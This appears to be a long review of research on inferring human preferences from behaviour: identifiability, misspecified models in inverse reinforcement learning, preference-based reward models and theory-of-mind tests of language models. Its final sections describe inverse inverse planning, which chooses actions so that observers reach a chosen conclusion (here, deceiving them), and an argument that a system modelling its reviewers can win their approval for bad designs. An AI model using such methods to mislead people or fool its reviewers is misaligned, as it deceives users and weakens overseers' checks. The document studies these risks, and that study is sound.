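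Assuming that people are resource-rational narrows down the possible planners, apparently without appealing to anyone's judgement. It rules out the anti-greedy planner, because resource-rational people don't consistently choose what they like least. The greedy pair remains possible, because someone who wants exactly what they do, and gets it without effort, is perfectly resource-rational. To identify any mistakes people make, researchers also have to restrict what people might want.

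Some theorists go further and treat biases as optimal for the environments in which humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this seems extremely difficult in practice, and that it assumes people's goals roughly match evolution's, which they don't. Any version of "people are resource-rational" is a claim about the planner, so it is a normative assumption too.

An assistant can also ask people what they want, but to use their answers it has to assume that they usually mean what they say. A smoker who says "I want to quit" has provided good evidence, but saying it is also an action that the smoker's planner produced. A person with an anti-greedy planner would say the opposite of what they wanted.

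*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) shows that asking people to compare options requires a model of how they answer. Suppose a person wants a robot to reach treasure quickly and sees two short clips. In clip A, the robot takes one step and ends at the left edge of a grid. In clip B, it takes two steps and ends nearer the treasure. The person chooses A because they wrongly believe that a robot that leaves the grid on the left reappears on the right, close to the treasure.

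A common model assumes that people compare only the rewards within each clip. It can't represent this belief. Another model assumes that people know how good each move really is. An assistant that uses it will infer that the person wants the robot at the left edge. Marklund and Van Roy instead score a clip as

rewards during the clip + V(final state)

where V is how well the person expects things to go from there. If each step costs 1 and the person values the two final positions at 9 and 6, clip A scores 8 and clip B scores 4. The mistaken belief then affects V, and the reward function still correctly represents a wish for treasure. Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works if a reward function can express the person's preferences, and if the person prefers whichever clip leads to the better future as they imagine it. The second condition excludes anyone who picks the worse future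 on purpose, so it does the same job as assuming that people mean what they say.

Observers could also look at how a person reaches a decision. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that only four tens can beat. Bob is betting confidently, and Alice calls, matching his bet so that they compare hands. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the tens. The two explanations give her exactly opposite reward functions. Someone who could read the procedure in her head could tell which explanation was right, but only if they already knew which part of the procedure represented her chance of winning.

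Each of these replies still needs a normative assumption, but the assumption can be mild. For example, it is much easier to accept that people don't aim for what they like least than that they choose the best option apart from random slips.

### When a small modelling error does little harm

Even with such assumptions, a designer's model of human behaviour will be slightly wrong. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how far a small error in the model can distort the inferred reward. It measures the model's error as the average amount by which its negative log-likelihood exceeds that of a perfect model.

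They first considered tasks with continuous actions, such as turning a dial. They proved that for any set of observations and any model, there is a possible person whom the model describes almost perfectly but whose reward function it gets badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

In their example, a person sets a slider between 0 and 1. Someone who wants a low setting usually chooses one, but is also drawn to one tiny spot at the top, where each setting is a billion times more likely than it otherwise would be. If the spot is a trillionth of the slider's width, the person still lands on it less than once in a thousand tries, so a model that omits this attraction is almost exactly right. But if the only observation falls on that spot, the model will infer that the person wants a high setting.

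Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely, since the quirk has to coincide with the data. They also proved an encouraging result:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error of the model

Here c measures how sharply the person's behaviour depends on the reward. If c = 4 and the model's error is 0.02, the average squared error in the reward is at most 0.01, which corresponds to a reward error of about 0.1. Cutting the model's error to a quarter would halve the reward error to about 0.05.

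This bound requires that once an action becomes less likely as a reward rises, it doesn't become more likely again as the reward rises further. Most of the biases Hong and colleagues simulated seem to satisfy this condition, but even a small maze can violate it. In one of their mazes, moving up is best when the unknown reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. They warn that a designer who relies on the bound when the condition fails could get a catastrophically wrong answer without knowing it.

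They tested the relationship between model errors and reward errors in three small grid mazes, where simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping or cared too little about later rewards. They also tested it in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. There, the pad's position had to be inferred. Reward errors stayed small when model errors were small.

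Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing the game and trained a network to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They then blended the imitation with a near-perfect player in different proportions, and used each blend as the model of the player when inferring the position of the pad. The inferences were more accurate when the blend was closer to the imitation.

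This is moderate evidence that better models lead to better inferences. But blending in the right answer is an unusually reliable way to improve a model. A designer who corrects one bias and leaves another has no guarantee of better inferences, especially if the two had been cancelling out. The proofs also assume that a correct model would identify the reward function uniquely, so they don't answer Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers both non-uniqueness and wrong models.

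### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Inverse reinforcement learning is the engineering term for inferring reward functions from behaviour. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) asked which errors in the assumed model of behaviour leave the conclusions intact, given unlimited data. A model tolerates an error in the strong sense if the inferred reward function still ranks every policy correctly, and in the weak sense if it still identifies the best policies.

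A model that assumes people always choose the best action tolerates no errors, even in the weak sense. The Boltzmann model tolerates a wrong value of β in the strong sense. If someone chooses tea over coffee on 73 per cent of mornings, an assistant that assumes β = 1 infers that tea is worth 1 more than coffee, and one that assumes β = 2 infers 0.5. Both conclude that the person prefers tea. But the size of the difference can matter when the assistant weighs it against the disutility of asking a question. If that disutility is 0.7, the assistant that infers 0.5 will never ask which drink the person wants, although asking might be worthwhile.

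In the weak sense, the Boltzmann model allows for any behaviour in which the best actions are the most likely. This includes many kinds of inconsistency, but not that of a smoker who wants to quit, because the smoker's most frequent action is the wrong one.

None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount rate or wrong beliefs about what actions do. For example, suppose a person can have an apple now, which they value at 1, or a cake in two days, which they value at 2 before discounting. They halve the value of anything for each day of delay, so the cake feels worth 0.5, and at β = 1 they take the apple 62 per cent of the time. An assistant that knows what the apple is worth, but assumes a discount of only 10 per cent a day, will conclude that the cake is worth 0.5 / 0.81 ≈ 0.62. If it can later offer either one immediately, it will bring the apple, even though the person values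 the cake twice as much.

The standard here is exact agreement, and Skalse and Abate expected a slightly wrong discount rate to lead to similar policies. They later examined how the size of an error matters in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), and concluded that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward function.

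Hong and colleagues reach a seemingly contradictory result under different conditions. Skalse and Abate look for guarantees that hold across reward functions in general, whereas Hong and colleagues assume that behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, and in their experiments only one number was unknown. An assistant that has to infer one number from a well-understood task is closer to Hong and colleagues' case, while one that has to learn everything a person cares about is closer to Skalse and Abate's.

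### Biases that reveal more than rational choices

A wrong model of people's biases does harm partly because biased behaviour contains a lot of information about what they want. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with different biases and measured how well an observer could infer their reward functions. In small random environments, when the observer's model of the bias was correct, biased people were sometimes easier to read than perfectly rational ones, which the researchers had not expected. This was true for at least one setting of every kind of bias except one based on prospect theory. Other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference harder.

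In their driving example, a driver has to merge into traffic and may care more or less about speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two cars either way, so an observer learns nothing about the driver's preference. A driver who plans three or five steps ahead also merges if they care little about speed, but swerves off the road to overtake if they care a lot. With four possible preferences, an observer typically gave the true one a probability of about 50 per cent when the driver planned three steps ahead and 44 per cent at five steps. At seven steps it was 25 per cent, the same as guessing.

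Random errors can be informative too. If someone always chooses tea, an observer learns only that they prefer it. If they choose it on 73 per cent of mornings, an observer who knows β can also work out roughly how much they prefer it.

The benefit disappears if the observer has the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues used a Boltzmann model to interpret people with other biases, the inferences were sometimes worse than the observer's starting guess. In one case, a short-sighted person walked to a small nearby reward because they hadn't looked far enough ahead to see a larger one. The observer, using the Boltzmann model, treated this as evidence that the larger reward wasn't worth much more.

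A rough model of the right kind was often enough to avoid this. Observers who knew that a person was short-sighted, but misjudged how much, usually did much better than those who assumed Boltzmann rationality. So did observers who modelled short-sightedness as steep discounting of future rewards when the person was actually limited in how far ahead they planned. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's result, because a model can infer preferences much better than the Boltzmann model does without recovering them exactly.

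All the people in these experiments were simulated because nobody can look up a real person's reward function to check an inference against it, a limitation that stems from the theorem. Asking people what they want would require a model of how they report it, and that model could also be wrong.

### Learning the biases instead of assuming them

A person's biases can be hard to know, so Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn them from data, using a neural network as the planner. In their example, a student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline. A system that assumes the wrong bias might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

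Because of the theorem, Shah and colleagues needed some assumptions. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This still allows a planner that seeks the lowest reward, so they added one of two further assumptions:

- **Some goals are known.** The network learns how the person plans from tasks where the reward function is known, then uses this to infer the rewards in other tasks.
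- **The person is close to optimal.** The network first learns to imitate a simulated optimal planner. It then adjusts both the planner and the rewards to fit the person's behaviour.

They tested both methods on 12 simulated people in 14-by-14 mazes in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. Six chose without noise: an optimal planner, a short-sighted one, an overconfident one, an underconfident one and two types of hyperbolic discounter. The other six were noisy versions of these. The table shows how much of the available reward a system would earn by planning perfectly with the rewards it had inferred.

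| Method | Average of all 12 | Optimal person | Optimal person with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal choice | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann choice | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% |
| Network, learns from known goals | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% |
| Network, starts near optimal and adjusts | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% |
| Network, adjusts from a random start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
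| Exact planner, no learning | 71.9% | 98.1% | 8.7% |

Learning the biases gave about 7 to 10 percentage points more reward than assuming Boltzmann choice. But a network plans less accurately than an exact algorithm, which removed much of the benefit. The exact planner did better than both learning methods for all six people without noise, even though it had no model of their biases. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximate planning dwarfs the gain from learning. This fits the noise-free cases well, but with noisy people the exact planner usually did worse and sometimes failed almost completely.

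The network with a random start began without the assumption that people are roughly rational, and it recovered almost none of the reward. Yet it predicted people's actions best. In new mazes with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72 per cent of the optimal person's actions, compared with 64 per cent for the version that started near optimal. This illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the network found a planner and a reward function that together fitted the behaviour well, even though the reward function was wrong.

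The study used 8,000 demonstrations per experiment, far more than an assistant could expect from one user. It also assumed that a person has the same biases in every task. Shah and colleagues point out that people may use different shortcuts in different areas of life, so a planner learned from someone's driving may not apply to their spending.

### Symptoms of a wrong model

Some faults in a system's model of a person cannot be detected from the person's behaviour. A system that reversed the signs of both the planner and the rewards would still predict every action correctly, so only its assumptions can prevent that mistake. Many other faults produce symptoms that a designer can look for.

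| Symptom | Likely fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The same mistake keeps recurring, and the model treats it as noise | A missing bias | Add that kind of bias, even with a rough guess at its strength |
| Inferred values change when only the delays have changed | A wrong discount rate | Infer the discount rate and the values together, from choices with several different delays |
| The person avoids something they say they like | They don't know it is available, or the system is wrong about what their actions do | Tell them about it, and check the system's model of the situation |
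| Every goal on the list makes the person's actions improbable | A missing goal | Include "something else" as a possibility, and ask |
| Predictions are accurate but the inferred wishes are absurd | An error in the planner, offset by an error in the rewards | Fit the planner on tasks where the person's goal is known |
| A small change to the model reverses the inferred preference | Too little evidence to separate the explanations | Choose an action that is acceptable under all of them, or ask |
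| The person rejects the system's conclusions more often than its starting guesses | A model that misreads the evidence | Go back to the starting guesses until the model is fixed |

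## Choosing between an explicit model of the person and a system trained for performance

Finding and repairing faults like these takes skilled work. Most AI assistants in use today contain no hand-written model of their users. Developers build them by performance-driven machine learning, training a large network to predict text, then to imitate good answers, and then to write answers that people prefer. Often they also train it on problems whose answers a computer can check.

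Each of these assistants can help with a huge range of tasks, such as drafting a letter of complaint, finding a bug in a program and explaining a tax form, although nobody listed those goals in advance. CLIPS, by contrast, needs a description of each new kitchen. If an assistant misunderstands a request, the user can usually correct it in a sentence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers now wrap such a model in a program called a harness, which lets it use tools, observe the results and continue without a person guiding each step.

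A network may also learn a good deal about people without anyone programming it in, because people's goals and beliefs shape the text they produce. In principle, an agent can respond perfectly to people without containing any explicit model of them. Whether training produces such an agent has to be tested.

### The model of the person inside preference training

Training on human preferences already relies on a model of the person. Raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers then fit a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r such that

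P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, named after the statisticians who published it in 1952. It is also the Boltzmann rule for two options, with β = 1 and r in place of utility. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r_A) gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

so only the gap between the scores matters. If a fraction q of raters prefer A, the best-fitting gap is ln(q / (1 − q)). Developers then train the assistant to write answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. A popular shortcut leaves out the separate reward model but makes the same assumption about raters.

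The formula treats all disagreement as random error about a single scale of quality. Suppose that of 100 raters, 73 always want a short answer and 27 always want a long one. The reward model scores the short answer higher by ln(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 1, as it would if every rater chose the short answer 73% of the time. An assistant trained to maximize this score then gives everyone short answers.

Developers who train on preferences have therefore adopted a cognitive model, and it is one of the simplest available. It describes only how raters compare answers. Any information about what a particular user wants or believes has to come from patterns the network learns from the data.

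### The Bitter Lesson

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made the best-known case against built-in knowledge in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, drawing on 70 years of AI research. In chess, programs that searched enormous numbers of moves beat programs built around human understanding of the game. In Go, programs that combined search with learning from self-play did the same. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook hand-written knowledge of words and sounds, and in computer vision, learned networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

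Sutton argues that built-in knowledge helps at first, and pleases the researcher, but then progress levels off. Computing power keeps getting cheaper, so methods that can use more of it eventually perform better. He names two such methods, search and learning. He advises researchers to build in only the ability to discover structure and to leave out, among other things, simple ideas about other agents.

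Some results in cognitive modelling fit this pattern. Neural networks caught up with hand-designed programs at recognising handwritten characters. The unrestricted network trained on thousands of gambles predicted choices better than prospect theory. Sutton expects larger learned systems to make knowledge like WatChat's list of 32 misconceptions unnecessary.

### How well the replies hold up

All of Sutton's examples have a score that anyone can check, such as who won the game or which word the speaker said, but there is no such check for what an assistant's user really wants. More computation improves whatever developers measure, so if they measure clicks, a larger system will get more clicks. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem supports this reply by showing that even perfect prediction of behaviour doesn't reveal which choices are mistakes.

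But the theorem applies to explicit models as well. It shows that developers must make some assumption about how people's choices relate to their wishes, and preference training makes one too. The theorem does not show that the assumption must be a detailed theory of planning and memory. The reply refutes the claim that scale alone produces alignment, but Sutton's argument needs only a weaker claim.

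Another reply is that structured models can also use more computation. Inverse planning consists largely of search, one of the two methods Sutton favours, and AssistanceZero combines search with learning in an assistance game. Zhi-Xuan reports that SIPS can process 10 to 75 actions per second on a single processor, and that the version for open-ended goals can take as little as 0.08 seconds per action. These speeds answer the worry that Bayesian inference is too slow. The description of the world is harder to scale, because faster processors don't supply the rules for how things such as an office coffee machine work. A language model can write those rules, as in LIRAS, but then much of the knowledge comes from a system trained for performance, which is roughly what Sutton would predict.

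A remaining objection to feedback training is that it rewards whatever raters approve of. This is true by construction, and adding raters doesn't help if they share a weakness. Suppose one medical answer is correct but cautious, another is wrong but confident, and 60 per cent of raters prefer the confident one. The reward model then scores the confident answer higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41. Collecting more ratings from similar raters would make this estimate more precise, but the wrong answer would still score higher.

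A better model of the raters could correct it. Developers could add a term b for the pull of a confident tone:

P(confident answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(gap in quality + b)))

They could estimate b from pairs of answers that experts have judged equally good. If raters pick the confident answer 70 per cent of the time, b is ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85. In the medical case, the gap in quality is then 0.41 − 0.85 = −0.44, so the correct answer ranks higher. The correction works only if confidence influences raters equally in both sets of answers, and only if somebody has thought of this bias.

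Developers don't need raters when a computer can check the answer, as with a mathematical proof or a program that has to pass tests. No such check exists for many personal decisions, such as whether to accept a job in another city.

### Tests of whether language models understand minds

An assistant without an explicit model of its user depends on what its neural network has learned about minds. Psychologists test children's theory of mind with false-belief stories. In the most famous one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves the marble to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it.

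As *ToMBench* (2024) recounts, Michal Kosinski and a group led by Sébastien Bubeck reported in 2023 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did remarkably well on theory-of-mind tests. But Tomer Ullman found that language models failed after trivial changes to the test stories, such as making a container transparent. Sceptics compared the models to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's posture. *FANToM* (2023) cited several broader tests on which language models had not reached human level.

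In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues gave people and language models a wider set of tests, including irony and indirect requests. GPT-4 matched or beat people on several, but did badly at noticing a faux pas. Cuzzolin (2026) reports in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* that the faux pas test was the only one on which Llama 2 beat people, and adds that most researchers have come to sceptical conclusions.

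Developers have since replaced all of those models, but one criticism of the tests still matters. In *Position*, a paper on why theory-of-mind benchmarks are broken, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) distinguish predicting what someone will do from acting sensibly on that prediction. We take for granted that people who can do one can do the other.

They tested this with 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. Llama 2 70B Chat predicted the move correctly 92 per cent of the time. If it had acted on its predictions, it would have scored 0.12 points a round less than perfect play. Instead it scored 0.86 less, while choosing at random scores 1 less. A simple program that counted past moves scored 0.08 less. These models are old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. But a test of predictions alone would still fail to detect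 the problem in an assistant that expects its user to be late and books the early train anyway.

Newer tests therefore require models to act. In *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026), pairs of players try to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. Each player has a profession. For example, a beekeeper and a baker might have to choose from "hive", "oven", "honey" and "house".

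- If both know each other's profession, they should pick "honey", which suits them both.
- If only the beekeeper knows the other's profession, and both are aware of this, they should pick "oven". The baker has no reason to think of hives.
- If neither knows, they should pick "house", the common word that has nothing to do with either profession.

Fourteen models each played 90 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always made the expected choice in the first two conditions. In the third, it did poorly unless the prompt told it to consider what the other player knew. Most of the other models, which had between 1 and 31 billion parameters, made the expected choice in only about 20 to 30 per cent of games in the second condition. Often the better-informed player failed to account for how little the other one knew. Gemini 3.1 Pro had generated the scenarios, so its word associations may have helped it.

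Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, tested GPT-5.4 and several open models on repeated hide-and-seek against algorithms that learn from their opponent's moves. The researchers knew exactly what each algorithm believed at every moment. Telling GPT-5.4 those beliefs raised the share of decisions on which it picked the best move from 67 to 96 per cent. When it had to infer the beliefs from the history of the game, its estimates were typically off by about 16 percentage points, whereas always answering 50 per cent would have been off by only about 11.

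GPT-5.4 was therefore much better at using information about beliefs than at inferring it. If the same is true with people, an explicit belief tracker could supply the information that the language model infers poorly. However, the opponents here were algorithms, and a model trained on human writing may be better at interpreting people.

Neither game measured how well people would do, but two other studies from 2026 included people. In CogGym, even the best models matched people's judgements much less closely than one half of the participants matched the other. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), participants gathered evidence and then chose the most probable answer. People and eight reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were about equally successful, while Centaur, which was trained on human choices, performed near chance.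 The reasoning models were better than people at drawing conclusions from the evidence they had, which they did almost perfectly, but worse at choosing what evidence to collect. An assistant also has to make this choice when it decides what to ask its user.

*ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) describes a keynote in which the psychologist Geoff Bird called for discarding most existing tests of theory of mind. He argued that the core of theory of mind is knowing how a person's traits carry over from one context to another. For example, an assistant might learn that someone who hates wasting food also hates throwing away old clothes. Tests built from separate short stories can't measure that.

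### Language models expect people to be too rational

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can predict people's decisions. The models reasoned step by step about gambles from Peterson and colleagues' dataset, then predicted what a participant would choose.

| Model | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with choosing the highest expected value |
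|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 |

People's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with the highest expected value. GPT-4o's predictions were much closer to perfect rationality than Llama 3 70B's, but no closer to what people chose. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its answers were closer to the human participants' choices than its predictions for people had been.

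In a reversed version of the task, the models read about pairs of decisions and judged which one showed a stronger liking for a particular candy. For example, someone who chooses a candy over two others shows a stronger liking for it than someone who had no alternative. GPT-4o's ranking of 47 such decisions correlated with people's at 0.97, and at 0.87 when electric shocks replaced the candies.

People interpret others as more rational than they are, and language models apparently do the same. A system that shares this mistake scores higher on tests that use observers' judgements as the standard. This weakens much of the evidence for both explicit models of the person and systems trained for performance.

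An assistant with this fault could give bad advice. Suppose someone pays $60 to insure a phone against an $800 loss. If the assistant assumes they are maximising expected value, it will conclude that they think the chance of losing the phone is at least 7.5 per cent. It might then explain that the real figure is 5 per cent. But the person may already know that and hate the thought of a large bill.

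All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and no direct retest on newer ones seems to have appeared. Several 2026 studies address the related question of how newer models choose for themselves. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave the same gambles to 20 models and 360 people. The choices of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated at 0.86 to 1 with maximising the expected payoff, compared with 0.14 for people. The researchers had picked gambles on which people tend not to maximise the expected payoff. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 accepted 99 per cent of gambles worth more than the safe option and 3 per cent of those worth less.

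Results for other choices are more mixed. Bini and Jin (2026) found that more advanced models gave more human-like answers on tasks about preferences, but often gave rational ones on tasks about beliefs. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested 12 models, including GPT 5.4, on choices between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. Like people, all 12 chose the expensive product more often when the prompt described the purchase as a treat. According to the theory the researchers tested, people do this because they care more about quality and less about price when buying a treat. Only 26 per cent of the combinations of model and prompt showed both more weight on quality and less on price.

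None of this shows how well the newer models predict people. An economist can maximise expected value in her own investments and still know that most people buy too much insurance. Centaur's results suggest that training on human choices can correct the bias for gambles, but its failures elsewhere show that the correction may not carry over to other decisions.

### Claims about planning from 2023 and 2024

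The case for explicit models has also rested on the claim that language models plan badly. Zhi-Xuan's statement says that CLIPS avoids the unreliability of language models at planning and theory of mind. For planning, it cites a 2023 study by Ida Momennejad and colleagues and a 2024 paper by Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues whose title begins "LLMs Can't Plan". For theory of mind, it cites *FANToM* and the NIPE paper, both from 2023.

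Agents built on language models now carry out long sequences of steps with tools and change course when a step fails, so the general claim that language models cannot plan is out of date. In the hide-and-seek study, when GPT-5.4 was given the rules its opponents used to update their beliefs, it did the calculations almost exactly at 96 per cent of the points tested. The claim about theory of mind also needs revising, because the newer tests found that ability varies with the model and the task.

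A suitable search algorithm is still guaranteed to find the shortest route on a correct map, whereas a language model is not. But an agent can now call a search algorithm as a tool, so systems without an explicit model of the user can also have this advantage. The search also requires the user's desired destination as an input.

### Which approach suits which task

| | Explicit model of the person | System trained for performance |
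|---|---|---|
| Range of requests | Goals and actions that someone has described | Almost anything a user can put into words |
| Engineering | New rules for each setting, unless a language model writes them | Very expensive training, then little work for each new task |
| Data | A few actions by the person, plus the designer's knowledge | Vast amounts of text and many human ratings |
| Calibration | Good if the model of the person is right, overconfident if it is wrong | Needs checking, since preference training can cause overconfidence |
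| Inspection | Developers can trace an error to a goal, belief or rule | Written reasoning may not match what produced the answer |
| New situations | Copes with new layouts under known rules, but not with unlisted goals | Usually gives a plausible answer, but failures are hard to predict |

Researchers have demonstrated explicit models mostly in small worlds that they specified by hand, such as mazes, letter blocks and a simulated household with a dozen possible goals. These results show that the method works when the hand-written description is accurate, but not how often such a description of an ordinary home or office would be accurate.

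A system trained for performance is the obvious choice for drafting an email, because the possible requests are endless and the user can see and reject a bad draft. An explicit model makes more sense for a robot that hands instruments to a surgeon, because the goals are few, the rules are known and a mistake may be irreversible. The choice is harder for long-term advice about health or money, where requests are open-ended but people's biases matter a great deal. In that case, a language model could handle the conversation while an explicit record of the person's goals and beliefs, which they could read and correct, guided the advice.

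A combined system also has to detect when a request is outside its explicit model. Suppose the explicit model covers 60 per cent of requests and gets 2 per cent of them wrong, while a language model gets 5 per cent of all requests wrong. If each request goes to the right component, the combined error rate is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.2 per cent. Now suppose the explicit model wrongly accepts one in ten of the requests it doesn't cover, and gets half of those wrong. The combined rate rises to 1.2 + 0.36 × 5 + 0.04 × 50 = 5 per cent, no better than the language model alone.

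### What a decisive comparison would need

A fair test would give both approaches the same information and set them to work for the same people. It would need

- a current language model, with access to the same tools and the same description of the situation as its rival;
- real users with their own goals, who say afterwards whether the help was what they wanted, and are asked again some weeks later in case they regret it;
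- cases in which the user is misinformed or tempted, since explicit models promise the most there;
- settings that neither team has seen, with a record of the hours and computation each team needs to prepare;
- scores for wrong actions, unnecessary questions and calibration, as well as for completed tasks;
- a version of the explicit system in which a language model replaces only the model of the person.

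The last condition matters because a complete system can perform better for reasons unrelated to its model of the user, such as a better map. The test would also have to be large. If one assistant succeeds in 80 per cent of sessions and the other in 85 per cent, researchers need about 900 sessions with each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level.

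No published study appears to meet these conditions. CLIPS and GPT-4V received different information. The LIRAS study came closest to equal information when a language model reasoned from the same symbolic description, but the study's standard was observers' judgements about characters in simple games. AssistanceZero helped real people, but the researchers had chosen the goal.

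## The harm that good models of people can do

WatChat searches for a programmer's misconception to correct it. With a different goal, the same kind of search could find the explanation most likely to create a misconception. Any system that can predict how evidence will change someone's beliefs can also choose which evidence to show them based on the beliefs it will produce.

### Choosing actions for what an observer will infer

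In *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning*, Chandra, Li and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a tool for animators. Inverse inverse planning starts with the conclusion an observer should reach and searches for actions that would lead an inverse planner to it.

One of their examples is a baby who may want a cupcake or some candy. Moving south suggests the candy, but it is also the best way to the cupcake. Moving west makes sense only for the cupcake. Suppose the audience expects the following:

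| What the baby wants | Probability of moving south | Probability of moving west |
|---|---|---|
| Cupcake | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Candy | 0.95 | 0.05 |

If both goals start out equally likely, a move south lowers the probability that the baby wants the cupcake to 0.60 / 1.55 = 39 per cent, and a move west raises it to 0.40 / 0.45 = 89 per cent. An actor who wants to show that the baby is after the cupcake should therefore go west, even though south is the better route to it. By the same calculation, a baby who wants the candy should also go west to mislead a sibling into thinking the cupcake is the goal.

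For longer scenes, the program searches for a whole script. In one setting, a robot can push a cube of cheese that is trying to reach one of two coloured tiles. To make the robot look helpful, the program maximises

Σ P(the robot is helping | everything shown up to time t)

where the sum runs over every moment of the animation. To get a plot twist, Chandra and colleagues asked for "helping" in the first half and "hindering" in the second. In the resulting animation, the robot pushes the cheese to its tile, then keeps pushing and traps it against a wall. A confidence trickster follows the same plan. The program also favours scripts in which the characters seem rational, because viewers learn little about a character's aims from movements that look random.

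These animations changed what people believed. Among 98 viewers, 73 per cent said the robot was helping when the program had designed the scene to show this, compared with 6 per cent when the robot carried out the best plan for helping. In another experiment, 35 people compared animations of a hopping lamp dragging boxes uphill. When the lamp mimed a struggle with a light box, 95.7 per cent thought the box was heavier than another of the same weight, and 68.6 per cent thought it was heavier than one that weighed five times as much.

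The viewers did not know that the lamp could mime, and a warning might have protected them. Suppose the sibling thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a baby who wants candy will go west to pretend it wants the cupcake. The probability of moving west for candy is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.335, and seeing the baby move west raises the probability that it wants the cupcake only to 54 per cent. But this suspicion makes it harder for an honest baby to show what it wants.

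Chandra and colleagues say that some researchers have already used similar methods to hide an agent's aims from hostile observers. Berke, Sterling and colleagues (2025) argue in *People use theory of mind to craft lies exploiting audience desires* that people do something comparable when they lie.

### The case for keeping models of people out

If a model of people makes manipulation easier, developers could try to build AI systems without one. Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this case in a 2019 essay, *Thoughts on Human Models*. Their definition of "human model" includes anything a system learns about what people approve of, so it covers both assistance games and training on human feedback.

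Kumar and Garrabrant's main concern is that an AI system with a good model of its reviewers is harder to check. Suppose a system designs a city's transport network, one in five of its designs is good, and experts approve 90 per cent of the good ones. If the system has no model of the experts, perhaps they also approve 10 per cent of the bad designs. An approved design is then good with probability 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08) = 69 per cent. If the system has learned what the experts like, perhaps they approve 60 per cent of the bad designs, and the probability falls to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.48) = 27 per cent. The experts are just as careful in the second case, but their approval is much weaker evidence that a design is good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject.

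Leaving out the human model doesn't remove this problem completely. Developers who keep revising a system until its designs pass review will also tend to select designs that fool the reviewers. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection pressure to be weaker, because it acts only when developers revise the system, whereas a system with a human model can aim at approval throughout its work.

They also worry about programming errors. A system that accurately models people needs only a small change to become one that manipulates them. In the kitchen example, replacing "helping" with "hindering" in the robot's objective would make it work against the person it was meant to help. A faulty system that only solves puzzles would probably do less harm than one that represents what people value and pursues the opposite. Even a system with the right values creates a risk, because outsiders could try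 to control it by threatening the things it cares about. A sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer.

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that avoiding human models has serious costs:

- Someone has to specify each task completely without relying on the system to work out what people mean, and such specifications usually leave out something people care about.
- A system that proves theorems or designs materials may be very capable, but it is unclear how to turn that capability into a future people want.
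- Information about people gets in anyway. A transport network is for human passengers, and even puzzles reveal something about whoever wrote them.
- Systems that model people may simply perform better.

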